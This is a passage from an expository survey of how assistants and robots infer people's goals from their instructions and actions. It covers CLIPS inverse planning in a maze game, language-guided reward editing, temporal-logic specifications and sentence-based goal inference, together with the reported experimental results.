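Conversation also differs from the mushroom task because the listener already knows something. The guide assumes that the forager knows nothing, so it never has to decide what can go unsaid. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested a speaker that does make this decision, with a machine speaking and people listening. The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers for four drones and had to spot three or four problems in about 17 seconds. A standard assistant announced each problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low." The other assistant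 kept track of what the participant had learned in a briefing and said only "battery low" when that was enough, which left time to mention another problem.

People understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones and spotted more problems overall. Earlier simulations had predicted that the best-informed listeners would gain most, because they could fill in the most missing information. But in the experiment, people whose briefing had covered few of the problems gained most. The planning assistant used the time it saved to tell them about things they could not otherwise have expected.

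## Inferring a goal from instructions and actions together

The shortened alerts in Das and colleagues' experiment worked because the listener already knew part of the message. Speakers also leave things out when the listener can see what they are doing. "Can you hold that door?" doesn't specify a door, but anyone watching the speaker walk towards one will know which is meant. A robot that hears only the words has to guess, while one that only watches has to wait until the speaker's path shows which door it is.

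*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying, Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum, presents an assistant that infers a person's goal from both instructions and actions. They call their method cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, or CLIPS. In inverse planning, a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning, an observer works out which goal would make someone's behaviour a sensible plan. A goal here is an end state, such as three plates on the table, that the person wants to reach with as little effort as possible.

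The main tests use a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems. A human player wants one of four coloured gems, and a robot helps. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. Both players can fetch keys, unlock doors and hand keys to each other, but only the human may pick up a gem. The robot can see the whole maze but doesn't know which gem the human wants. In one puzzle with three red keys, the human asks, "Can you pass me the red key?"

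### A speaker who plans for two

The human and the robot are in an assistance game, in which they want the same outcome but only the human knows what it is. In an ideal solution, the human would consider what the robot will infer, the robot would take that into account, and so on. Such solutions are usually too hard to compute, and they may assume more strategic thinking than people do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replace this with a simpler model in which the human makes one plan for both players, carries out their own part and expects the robot to do the rest. The idea comes from research on how people cooperate. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) calls it the "Imagined We", because each partner privately imagines a "we" with its own beliefs, desires and intentions.

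The plan follows the Boltzmann formula, with costs in place of rewards:

P(h, b | s, g) ∝ exp(−β · Q(s, h, b))

Here s is the current state of the maze, g is the goal, h is the human's move and b is the robot's. Q is the expected cost of reaching g if the two players make those moves now.

The model assumes that partners already share a plan, so taken literally, it leaves them with nothing to tell each other. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this oddity in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, an earlier version of this work, and defend the model as a useful approximation. But the speaker in CLIPS never considers what the robot doesn't know. A real person who saw three red keys might say "the red key by the stairs", while the CLIPS speaker has no reason to add the location.

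### From the plan to the sentence

CLIPS turns a plan into words in four steps. It first runs the plan forward to get a list of coming moves. It then keeps only the salient actions, those worth mentioning, which in the maze are picking up a key, handing one over and unlocking a door. Next it picks up to three of these actions at random and combines them into a command in a formal notation, roughly "you hand me a key, and the key is red". The command specifies the key's colour but not which key it is, so all three red keys lead to the same command. Finally, a language model estimates the probability that someone would express this command as "Can you pass me the red key?"

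The language model therefore only scores a sentence that the human has already said, given 18 examples of commands paired with sentences. It isn't given the maze, and it doesn't make a plan or write a reply. For the maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used curie, a small version of GPT-3 that had not been trained to follow instructions, because such training tends to make a model's probabilities overconfident. Colas and colleagues later used Llama in much the same role.

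Several commands could lie behind the same sentence, so CLIPS adds up their contributions:

P(u | plan) = Σ P(u | c) · P(c | plan)

where the sum runs over the possible commands c. The belief update after each turn is then

new P(g) ∝ old P(g) · P(h | plan for g) · P(u | plan for g)

with the last factor included only if the human spoke. In CLIPS, the chance of speaking at all is the same for every goal, so silence tells the robot nothing. In the 2023 version, by contrast, the human spoke 95% of the time if the plan contained something to ask for and 5% of the time if it didn't. Silence there suggested that the human needed no help.

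Some made-up numbers show how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose the human needs a red key from the robot to reach the yellow gem, a red key and a blue key to reach the red gem, only a blue key to reach the blue gem, and no help to reach the green gem. The human's first few steps fit the yellow and blue gems four times as well as the red and green gems. Someone who wants the yellow gem would ask only for the red key. Someone who wants the red gem could ask for the red key, the blue key or both, so they ask for only the red key a third of the time. Someone who wants the blue or green gem would ask for only the red key by mistake, with a probability of 1%.

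| Gem | Before any evidence | After the steps alone | After the sentence alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 25% | 40% | 74% | 91% |
| Red | 25% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Blue | 25% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Green | 25% | 10% | 1% | under 1% |

The steps leave yellow and blue as the main candidates, and the sentence leaves yellow and red, so yellow is the only gem that fits both. The yellow and red gems both require a red key, but the sentence favours yellow because a person going for the red gem would often have mentioned the blue key as well. CLIPS can therefore use an omission as evidence even though the speaker it models doesn't weigh one sentence against another.

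To choose a key, the robot averages the remaining cost for each possible move over the goals, weighting each goal by its probability, and takes the move with the lowest average. In the puzzle, CLIPS inferred that the human wanted the yellow gem and fetched Key 2, the red key used in the plan for that gem. The words alone would have fit Key 1 or Key 4 equally well.

CLIPS also infers β from the human's moves instead of fixing it in advance, starting with a prior over 33 values between 1/8 and 32. As a result, it relies less on the path of someone who wanders. In the maze, it also considers four sets of action costs. In all four, the cost of picking up a key is five times as high for the human as for the robot. A person who asks for a key they could have fetched may therefore just be saving effort, so the robot doesn't have to explain the request by a different goal.

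### Why the robot must not learn from its own behaviour

The human's plan includes the robot's moves, but a robot that treats its own moves as further evidence about the human's goal can become confident in the wrong one. Suppose the robot thinks the human is equally likely to want the green gem, which requires no help, or the yellow gem, which requires a red key. The robot would wait 90% of the time under the plan for the green gem, but only 10% of the time under the plan for the yellow gem, because it would usually be fetching the key. Unsure what to do, the robot waits for three turns. If it counts each wait as evidence, the odds in favor of green rise to 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, and it becomes 99.9% sure that the human needs no help. It therefore keeps waiting, and each further turn makes it more certain.

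The mistake is in the likelihood. The robot's waiting came from its own decision, which it made without knowing the goal, so the waiting can't reveal anything about the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues correct this by treating the robot's moves as interventions, which they write with Judea Pearl's do-operator:

P(g | u, h, do(b))

The "do" marks b as something the robot imposed from outside the human's plan. In the calculation, this only means leaving out the factor for the probability of the robot's own move, as the belief update given earlier already does.

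The robot can still learn from the results of its moves. If it waits and the human turns back to fetch the key alone, the human's move is evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) makes the same point about sequence models, which predict the next item in a series and can also choose actions. A model that treats its own outputs as evidence about hidden facts develops what the paper calls self-delusions.

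If both players know the goal, an outside observer should count the robot's moves as well as the human's, because they are equally informative. In a 2023 experiment, Ying and colleagues showed 120 participants animations of a human and a robot working in the maze, half of them with the human's opening instruction and half without. Participants' average judgments correlated with the model's at 0.97 with the instruction and 0.93 without it.

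The instruction mainly helped people infer the goal sooner. At the start, participants who saw the instruction gave the true gem a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for those who didn't. By the end, the two groups were at 0.94 and 0.92. An early inference is much more useful to an assistant, because there may be little left to help with by the time the human's path makes the goal obvious.

### How well CLIPS did

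Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze puzzles and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household. They designed the problems around kinds of vagueness they had noticed when watching people communicate. Some requests could refer to several objects, some mentioned only part of what the human needed, and some also described what the human was about to do. The results therefore show how CLIPS handles vague requests, but not how often real requests are vague.

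For comparison, 100 people each judged 15 of the maze puzzles. They watched the human's moves, read the instruction, and ticked every gem the human might plausibly want and every key or door the robot should deal with. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that were chosen. Plan length is how long it took to reach the gem, scaled so that CLIPS equals 1.

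| | Probability given to the true gem | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
| CLIPS, language only | 0.55 | 90% | 83% | 1.26 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 65% | 54% | 1.55 |
| Literal, naive | – | 58% | 47% | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | 37% | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 83% | 85% | – |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so the actions-only version and GPT-4V were barely better than chance. No method could reach 1, because some puzzles leave several gems possible even after all the evidence. CLIPS could still help in such cases. In one puzzle with two red doors, the human asked CLIPS to unlock a red door, and it opened the one that led to both likely gems.

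CLIPS's judgments also resembled people's. Its probabilities for the gems correlated with the raters' average at 0.93, and its choices of keys and doors at 0.96. A typical rater's correlation with that average was lower, at 0.85 for gems and 0.87 for keys and doors. For gems, the model's correlation fell to 0.74 using language alone and to 0.15 using actions alone.

In the household problems, the robot had to pick the human's task from 6 to 12 possibilities. In one problem, the human puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot has to work out from the plates that it should bring three of each. CLIPS gave the true task an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from language alone and 0.25 from actions alone. It brought everything the human needed in every problem, though it sometimes brought extra items.

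Actions alone scored low partly because the robots stopped updating their beliefs once the human had spoken, a limit set to match what the raters had seen. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the robots keep learning from the human's later moves, the actions-only robot's precision in the maze rose from 43% to 88%. Its plans went from 68% longer than those of the original CLIPS to 15% longer, while the language-only robot's plans stayed 26% longer because the human said nothing more. In the household, the actions-only robot's plans were 3% longer than the original CLIPS's. A robot that has time to watch the human can thus largely make up for not hearing the instruction.

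Continued updating also fixed CLIPS's one clear failure in the maze. In that puzzle, the human's early moves were inefficient for the gem they wanted, so CLIPS inferred the wrong gem and confidently gave the wrong help. With continued updating, it chose the right keys and doors in all 30 puzzles. But in one household problem, updating caused a new failure, in which the robot and the simulated human kept reacting to each other without making progress.

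### What the literal robots missed

The literal robots ignored the human's movements and possible goals. Each robot listed the commands it could carry out in the current maze, with up to three actions per command, and used a language model to score how likely the human's sentence was given each command. It then turned a probable command into a small goal. For example, "Can you pass me the red key?" became the goal of reaching a state in which the human holds any red key that the robot picked up.

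Three keys satisfy this goal. The naive version chose one at random, and the efficient version chose whichever let it comply fastest. Their plans were 55% and 54% longer than CLIPS's, respectively, so complying faster barely helped. The red key that is easiest to deliver isn't necessarily the one that gets the human to the gem soonest.

Partial instructions caused a different problem. In one puzzle, the human asked for a red key but needed two to reach the red gem. CLIPS brought both, because in its model, speakers often mention only part of a plan. The literal robots brought one key and stopped. Under the test's rules, only the human could move after that, so the human had to do the rest alone.

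Joint instructions describe both players' moves, as in "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" The first half shows which route the human has in mind. In one such puzzle, the human asked the robot to unlock a blue door and mentioned going for a red key, and CLIPS used this to pick the right blue door. The literal robots' commands could contain only the robot's own actions, so they could not use the human's half of the sentence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cut that half before giving these robots the instruction, to make it easier to interpret.

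This makes the comparison somewhat unfair. A listener could take "I'm getting the red key" as a literal statement of what the human will do next, and plan around it without considering why the human said it. The language-only version of CLIPS is a better test of what the speaker model adds. It also ignores the human's movements, but it assumes that the words come from someone with a goal and a plan. Its precision was 90%, compared with 65% for the better literal robot. In the maze, most of the improvement over literal listening therefore came from inferring the speaker's plan from words alone.

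### GPT-4V and its successors

GPT-4V was the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepted images. It received the rules of the game, the instruction and the last frame of the animation the raters had watched. Given "Can you pass me the red key?", it picked the red gem because the key was red, and sent the robot for Key 1. In other puzzles it overlooked doors or referred to labels that didn't exist. Its reasoning about which keys open which doors was mostly sound, so it seems to have failed largely because it couldn't read the picture. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the maze.

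In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) adapted 16 of the mazes and gave them to later models as text. With seven worked examples and some extra rules in the prompt, GPT-4o identified the human's goal in 85% of 20 scenarios and DeepSeek-R1 in 80%, about the same as the 52 student participants. With a simpler prompt, the two models scored only 50% and 60%, often because they took the request too literally. When asked to unlock a red door while a blue one also blocked the way to the gem, they tended to treat unlocking the red door as the whole task, much as the literal robots did with partial instructions.

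Better models have since narrowed the gap on tasks with pictures too. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 30 two-player mazes. The correlation with people's judgments was only 0.36 for GPT-4o, but 0.81 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.78 for a system that used explicit inverse planning. The correlation between one half of the human raters and the other was 0.73, so the test couldn't show whether o3 or the inverse-planning system was better.

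In a May 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan describes CLIPS as much more reliable than language models on their own. That was true of GPT-4V, but the original comparison isn't evidence about current models.

### What the designers built in by hand

CLIPS works through a complete list of possible goals, and in every test the human's real goal was on it. This search would take too long with many more goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) avoids the fixed list by having a language model suggest goals as the task goes on.

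The designers also decided by hand which actions a speaker might mention and how a command could combine them. In the maze, they excluded commands with more than two kinds of action and commands that concerned only the speaker's own moves. In the household, they excluded any mention of the speaker's moves, so the speaker model doesn't include statements like "I'll do the plates."

Every command is a piece of a plan, so the speaker can't forbid anything either. If a real person said "Leave the blue key alone", the language model would still give the sentence some probability under each command, probably the highest under commands that involve the blue key. The robot would then favour goals that require that key, the opposite of what the person meant, and nothing in the calculation would indicate that the sentence matched none of the commands.

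The modeled speaker is also too competent. Ying and colleagues point out that people in their 2023 model always describe the most efficient plan, while real people forget things or have a worse plan in mind. They also noticed that the inference could go wrong when a human stood still for a few extra turns. CLIPS's flexible β and alternative costs accommodate some of this behavior, but the human still has to be following a reasonably efficient joint plan.

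The measurements of helpfulness depend on the same assumption. The 100 raters judged recorded scenes, and no real person received help from the robot. The plan lengths come from a simulated human, who follows a prepared plan and switches to a good joint plan if the first becomes impossible. This human gives up on the robot only when the robot's behaviour is ten times more likely to be random than helpful. A real person might lose patience sooner, repeat the request or fetch the key themselves.

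Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, tested an assistant with human users. They argue that earlier methods of this kind, including CLIPS, make strong assumptions about human behaviour, require a lot of computation, or both. They instead train a small model to infer goals in a single step, rewarding it for goals that make the person's actions probable. Most of the planning then happens during training instead of while the person waits.

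Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues have published their code and both sets of problems. But OpenAI withdrew curie in January 2024, so nobody can reproduce the maze results exactly.

CLIPS also learns nothing about the person that would help with the next task. It starts every puzzle by assigning equal probability to the four gems, even if the same person has chosen the yellow one every time so far. Lin and colleagues' booking agent, by contrast, carries its beliefs from one trip to the next.

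## How the possible objectives are represented

CLIPS chooses among four gems, and Lin and colleagues' booking agent chooses among sets of eight weights. In both cases, the designers fixed the possible objectives before anyone spoke, so an instruction could only shift probability among them and could not raise the probability of an objective whose prior was zero.

This kind of failure is hard to notice because the posterior always adds up to 1, even when every available objective explains the command poorly. Suppose a household robot hears, "Mop the floor, then bring coffee, and keep off the rug until it is dry." The robot can represent only two attitudes to the rug, that the person wants it off the rug for good or that the person doesn't mind. Someone with the first attitude might use these words one time in a thousand, and someone with the second one time in ten thousand. Starting from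 even odds, the robot becomes 91% sure that the rug is permanently off limits.

The difficult words in the instruction are "then", which puts the tasks in order, and "until", which makes the prohibition temporary. "It" is difficult too, because it could mean the rug or the floor. How much of this the robot can capture depends on whether it represents objectives as weights, logical formulas, programs or plain sentences.

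### Weights on features

Most of the models described so far represent each possible objective as a weighted sum of features. For the household robot, the features might be the area of clean floor, the cups of coffee delivered, the steps taken on the rug and the distance travelled. The robot can learn from language which weights to change and in which direction, and *QuickLAP* combines this information with physical corrections.

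Suppose the robot is about to cross the rug with the coffee. The person pushes the robot aside and says, "Keep off the rug." The new route has three fewer steps on the rug but is two steps longer overall. A robot that learned only from the push would lower the weight on rug steps but also raise the weight on distance, as if the person preferred longer routes.

The words can separate these two effects. One language model picks out the relevant features, and another proposes changes to their weights. For each feature, a number v controls how far the weight can move, and it is much higher if the feature is relevant. A second number, s, is the uncertainty about the words, and it is low if the second model is confident. The robot then changes each weight by

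change = (s · push + v · words) / (s + v)

Here "words" is the change the language model proposed. "Push" is the change the robot would have made from the push alone, which is v times the change in the feature.

If v is 1 for the rug and 0.01 for distance, the weight on distance rises by at most 0.02 instead of 2. The push alone would lower the weight on the rug by 3. If the language model proposes lowering it by 2 and s is 0.5, the weight falls by about 2.3. A vague "Careful!" would give a higher s, so the robot would rely more on the push.

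The method was tested on simulated roads with traffic cones, puddles and other cars, by measuring the error in the learned weights. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with steering corrections alone and 0.30 when language only marked the relevant features. It was 0.08 with the full method, which also uses language to learn which way the person wants those features to change. For a simulated robot arm, marking the relevant features barely reduced the error, from 0.102 to 0.100, while the full method reduced it to 0.044.

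In these simulations, a version that left the push out of the formula did about as well as the full method. Its language model still received a description of what the push had changed, and the simulated users mostly referred to the robot's features fairly directly. Real people were less direct. In a study with 15 non-experts at a steering wheel, some said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond directly to any of the robot's features. The full method had a significantly lower error than the language-only version in this study. It also handled a case where a participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle.

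### When the feature is missing

Changing the weights doesn't help if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that uses language to change the list of features. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the distance to the laptop, broadens this to cover all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The language model GPT-4o proposes the edits and writes the code that computes the new features. Demonstrations then set the weights. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2026) also combine language with demonstrations in *Masked IRL*, which uses a language model to help choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

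For the household robot, FLEX could add "steps on a wet rug". This would capture "until it is dry", as long as the robot can tell whether a rug is wet.

The FLEX team compared its method with three others in small navigation tasks that required different edits. One could only add features, one started with a long list of features and removed those that seemed irrelevant, and one used a single language model prompt to generate a complete new list. In the table, a score of 0 is the worst possible route and 1 is the best.

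| Edits the task required | Add only | Remove only | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Broadening | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Removing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Adding and removing | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The single-prompt method used the same language model as FLEX, so the gap between them comes from FLEX splitting the job into steps. The single-prompt method did best on a task with two edits and worst on the simplest task, which would make it hard to rely on.

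In longer tests with a simulated robot arm, the corrections built on each other over five stages. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people then typed their own corrections and rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences.

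FLEX is derived from Bayes' rule, but its language model returns one new list of features, not probabilities over several lists. If it broadens "laptop" to "electronics" and the person was worried only about that laptop, the robot keeps no record of the narrower reading. The method also uses language only to choose features, so "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" does not change their weights. The method works less well for people with unusual preferences because it relies on the language model's common sense.

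### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Even with the right features, a simple weighted sum doesn't capture the order that "then" specifies. A robot that earns points for a clean floor and for delivered coffee can score the same total in either order. The designer could reward coffee only when the floor is already mopped, but this works only if the robot's state description includes whether the mopping is done. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called a Markov reward, and most reinforcement learning uses this kind.

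*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. Another, with two situations and two actions, requires the agent to use each action in exactly one situation.

A household example shows why the second task is impossible. The robot has to mop one room and vacuum the other, and the person doesn't care which is which, so both arrangements must get the highest possible reward. If mopping the kitchen got more reward than vacuuming it, the robot could improve on the arrangement with the vacuumed kitchen by mopping there instead. The two tools must therefore get equal reward in the kitchen, and by the same argument in the hall. But then mopping both rooms gets as much reward as doing the task correctly. A robot that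 remembers which tool it used in the first room avoids this problem, because the reward for the second room can depend on that memory.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets could not be expressed by any reward. The more the acceptable behaviours differed from each other, the fewer sets a reward could express. These results depend partly on requiring all acceptable behaviours to tie for best. More sets become expressible if the acceptable behaviours only have to beat the unacceptable ones.

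The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, even when a reward can express a task in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both. This is a problem for translating commands into rewards, because the main attraction was that the reward would still make sense after the environment changed, such as when someone moved the truck.

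Adding memory to the state is a standard fix, but it is hard to apply when the robot is still inferring the objective. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, point out that a learner who doesn't know the reward can't know which part of the past matters. Remembering everything is also impractical, because with four possible moves per step there are over a trillion sequences of moves after 20 steps. They instead consider only objectives that a course of action either meets or fails, and store the possible histories in a compact diagram whose size grows in proportion to the number of steps.

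### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Linear temporal logic is a common way to write such pass-or-fail objectives. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 to describe how computer programs behave over time. A formula is true or false of a whole sequence of events, and three operators do most of the work:

- "Always p" means that p holds at every step from now on.
- "Eventually p" means that p holds at some step, now or later.
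- "p until q" means that q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that.

With these, the household instruction becomes

eventually (coffee delivered)
and (no coffee delivered) until (floor mopped)
and (robot off the rug) until (rug dry)

The second line also covers the order to mop, because an "until" formula is true only if its second half happens.

Writing the formula means settling questions that the person never thought about. This version takes "it" to be the rug. If "it" is the floor, "always, if the floor is wet, the robot is off the rug" is a safer last line than "(robot off the rug) until (floor dry)". The floor is dry when the person gives the order, so the "until" condition is met before the robot has done anything, and the robot may drag a dripping mop across the rug. The original formula counts the whole task as a failure if the rug never dries. Once the rug has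 been dry for a moment, the formula also allows the robot onto the rug even if someone spills water there later.

Most people can't write these formulas, so researchers train systems to translate English into them. Earlier translators needed thousands of sentences that people had paired with formulas. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) needed at most 12. Pan, Chou and Berenson started from a list of possible formulas, turned each into stiff English, and had GPT-3 reword every sentence in ten ways. They then trained a smaller language model to translate the reworded sentences back into formulas, and restricted its output to formulas on the list.

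The translator was right about 75% of the time on three sets of robot commands, and 95% on average when trained on the full human datasets. Some errors may come from the rewording step. In one example, the original sentence tells the robot to go through the blue or red room and finally to the yellow one, but one of GPT-3's rewordings only describes what someone would have to do to reach the yellow room, without telling the robot to go there.

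A translator of this kind gives one formula per sentence. If the translator misinterprets the word "it", the robot has no other formula to consider.

### Probabilities over formulas

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, keep many candidate formulas and assign each a probability. They introduced the method in 2018 for learning from correct demonstrations, and the 2019 version can also learn from failed ones. The method learns from behaviour rather than language, but it shows what a prior over formulas can look like.

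Temporal logic has infinitely many formulas, so the method uses a template with three parts. The first lists conditions that must always hold, the second lists subtasks that must eventually be completed, and the third puts subtasks in order. The mopping and coffee examples fit this template easily. The rug example fits only if the designer treats "the rug is dry" and "the robot is on the rug" as two subtasks that must happen in that order.

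To draw a formula from the prior, the method includes each possible "always" and "eventually" condition with 80% probability. It then arranges the subtasks in a single chain, several independent chains, or branching trees, where a subtask must come before everything on the branches below it.

The likelihood favours more demanding formulas, because each extra condition doubles the probability of a demonstration that satisfies the formula. Suppose someone shows the robot the housework five times and always mops before making coffee. The demonstrations are then 2⁵, or 32, times as probable under a formula that includes this order as under one that omits it. Someone who didn't care about the order would mop first about half the time, and so would do it five times in a row only about once in 32. Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that gives the same value to every formula the demonstrations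 satisfy. It tended to favour simple formulas that were true of all the demonstrations but left out much of the task.

People make mistakes, so one demonstration that violates a formula doesn't rule it out. Under the settings used, one violation cancels the evidence from four demonstrations that satisfy the formula.

In the main real-world test, six people set a dinner table 71 times. They had to keep their hands away from a centrepiece, put out the right pieces for the meal, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the prior that uses independent chains, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With the branching prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula contained an extra rule, that the fork goes down before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this, but people had done it in all but four demonstrations. Those four exceptions cancel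 only 16 of the other 67, so the method inferred a requirement from what was only a habit. A person could correct this by saying "fork and spoon in any order".

The formulas are also easy to check. Shah and colleagues used the method to predict how an expert would judge 24 simulated air-combat missions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions scored between 0.67 and 0.88 for the three mission objectives. Neural networks scored between 0.48 and 0.53 because they had learned to predict the most common outcome every time. When the objective was to lose no more than a quarter of friendly aircraft, the most probable formula included that limit, but it also required shooting down three quarters of the enemy. This had often happened in successful missions but wasn't part of the objective. Anyone reading the formula can see this mistake and delete the condition.

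In tasks with four or five places to visit, inference took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50, which is too slow for a robot waiting to be told what to do next. A competing method that searched formulas in order of length did not finish within 24 hours once it had to consider formulas with five or more conditions.

### Objectives written as programs

A program can remember what has happened, so it can express "then" and "until" as well as amounts of reward. Part of the household objective might look like this:

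    if coffee_delivered and floor_mopped: reward = reward + 10
    if on_rug and rug_wet: reward = reward - 5

A program can also describe how the world works. If it includes the rule that a wet rug dries in an hour, the robot can plan to bring the coffee back across the rug later instead of checking every minute whether the rug is dry.

The artificial game player in Colas and colleagues' paper infers programs that describe both a game's rules and how to win. The programs are written in a small language for video games and specify what kind of thing each object is, what happens when two objects collide, what earns points, and what wins or loses the game. The prior favours programs with few rules, giving any two kinds of object a 25% chance of affecting each other and the destruction of each kind a 10% chance of counting towards a win or loss.

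With just five kinds of object, there are more than 10²⁰ possible programs. The player keeps 20 of them at a time, dropping the improbable ones and copying the better ones. It also tries changing one rule at a time, and accepts or rejects each change according to how it affects the posterior. To test a program against experience, the player runs it 20 times from an earlier position and counts how often it produces what happened.

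The player uses advice both as evidence about the programs and to choose which ones to try. After the message "yellow kills you", a language model answers multiple-choice questions about the yellow object, and its answers make the player more likely to try programs in which yellow objects are deadly. When advice served only as evidence, the player still learned faster than from experience alone, but significantly more slowly than when it used advice in both ways.

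The artificial player finished all ten games within ten lives, and the typical person finished nine. A standard deep reinforcement learning system didn't complete a single level in that time. Llama 3.1 70B, playing by itself, completed one level in each of three games and none in the other seven. Llama is a weak baseline by current standards, but it also interprets the advice for the artificial player, so the comparison shows how much the programs and the planner added.

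The choice of programs also limits which advice is useful. The artificial player learned more from advice written by other artificial players than from human advice, even when the artificial writers had only watched humans play. This suggests that the difference lay in how they wrote. Their messages described the rules one by one, in a form that matched the programs. General strategies from people, such as "take time to look for safe patterns", don't correspond to any rule of the game.

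Colas and colleagues expect that moving from this small language to a general one like Python would require better methods for writing and searching through programs.

### Goals kept as sentences

The last option is to leave the goals in ordinary language. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, represent each possible goal as a sentence, such as "I want cocoa" or "I want noodles". For each goal, they prompt a language model to play a person who has it, and calculate the probability that this person would say what the user said. Someone who wants cocoa is more likely to say "I'd like something sweet" than someone who wants noodles, so that statement raises the probability of the cocoa goal. Their system, GOOD, can therefore apply Bayes' rule to any goal that can be written as a sentence.

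GOOD can also detect when the right goal is missing from its list. The list always includes an "unspecified" goal, for which the language model simulates a person with no particular aim. A request like "I'd like something refreshing" can fit this person better than someone who wants cocoa or noodles. In that case, GOOD prompts a language model to suggest new goals.

The household robot from the start of this section could use the same check. If an ordinary person with unknown wishes would say "until it is dry" one time in 500, that explains the phrase better than either of the robot's theories about the rug, and the robot can infer that it needs a better theory. The same comparison could help CLIPS detect sentences like "Leave the blue key alone", which none of its commands can explain. The comparison only requires a language model that can estimate how probable an utterance is without being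 given a goal, so goals don't have to be sentences.

Ma and colleagues first tested the inference step on multiple-choice questions. For each of the five answers to a question, GPT-4o-mini wrote four rewordings, which gave 20 possible goals. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 identified the right answer 94% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so 88% of the time. Adding the unspecified goal lowered both scores by one or two points.

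They then compared the whole system, GOOD, with two reduced versions, using simulated users who wanted groceries or help around the house. GOOD did significantly better than the version that kept the list of goals but asked a language model to pick the most likely one instead of calculating probabilities. The other version had no list of goals and planned directly from the conversation. Human judges found no significant difference between its results and GOOD's in either setting, although a language model acting as judge preferred GOOD's grocery baskets. With only ten grocery shoppers and five household users, the test could easily have missed a small benefit, but it gives little reason to think that listing goals explicitly improved the results for users.

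Using sentences as hypotheses also causes a problem, because Bayes' rule assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true, and sentences can overlap in meaning. Suppose a robot thinks "wants coffee" and "wants tea" are equally probable, and then adds "wants a cup of coffee" to the list. If it gives all three equal probability, the probability of coffee rises to two thirds, though the robot has learned nothing. The multiple-choice test avoided this problem by counting any rewording of the right answer as correct. A robot in a kitchen would have to work out which sentences describe the same goal.

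BALI, the method of Ghose and colleagues, also represents goals as sentences but takes the person's actions into account. As someone cooks, a language model proposes possible dishes and scores how well each one fits what the person has said and done. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and picks an action that suits the plausible dishes and the stated preferences. The language model produces the scores directly, without a speaker model like GOOD's.

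Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. In each one, a simulated person gave two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and made one of 30 dishes, which took about 23 steps on average. The robot did not know the list of dishes. Every row of the table except the last shows results with a small language model.

| Method | Most probable dish was right | Right dish in top three | Unnecessary steps |
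|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing each action | 56% | 87% | 13.1 |
| Person's actions only | 50% | 87% | 11.8 |
| GOOD | 57% | 90% | 13.4 |
| BALI, no questions | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| BALI, with questions | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |
| BALI, with questions and a larger model | 79% | 99% | 3.1 |

Without questions, BALI identified the right dish only slightly more often than GOOD but took about a third as many unnecessary steps. GOOD acted on the single most probable dish and ignored what the person had already done. BALI looked ahead and favoured actions that were useful for several dishes, so a wrong first guess mattered less. The comparison is therefore a better test of planning than of goal inference.

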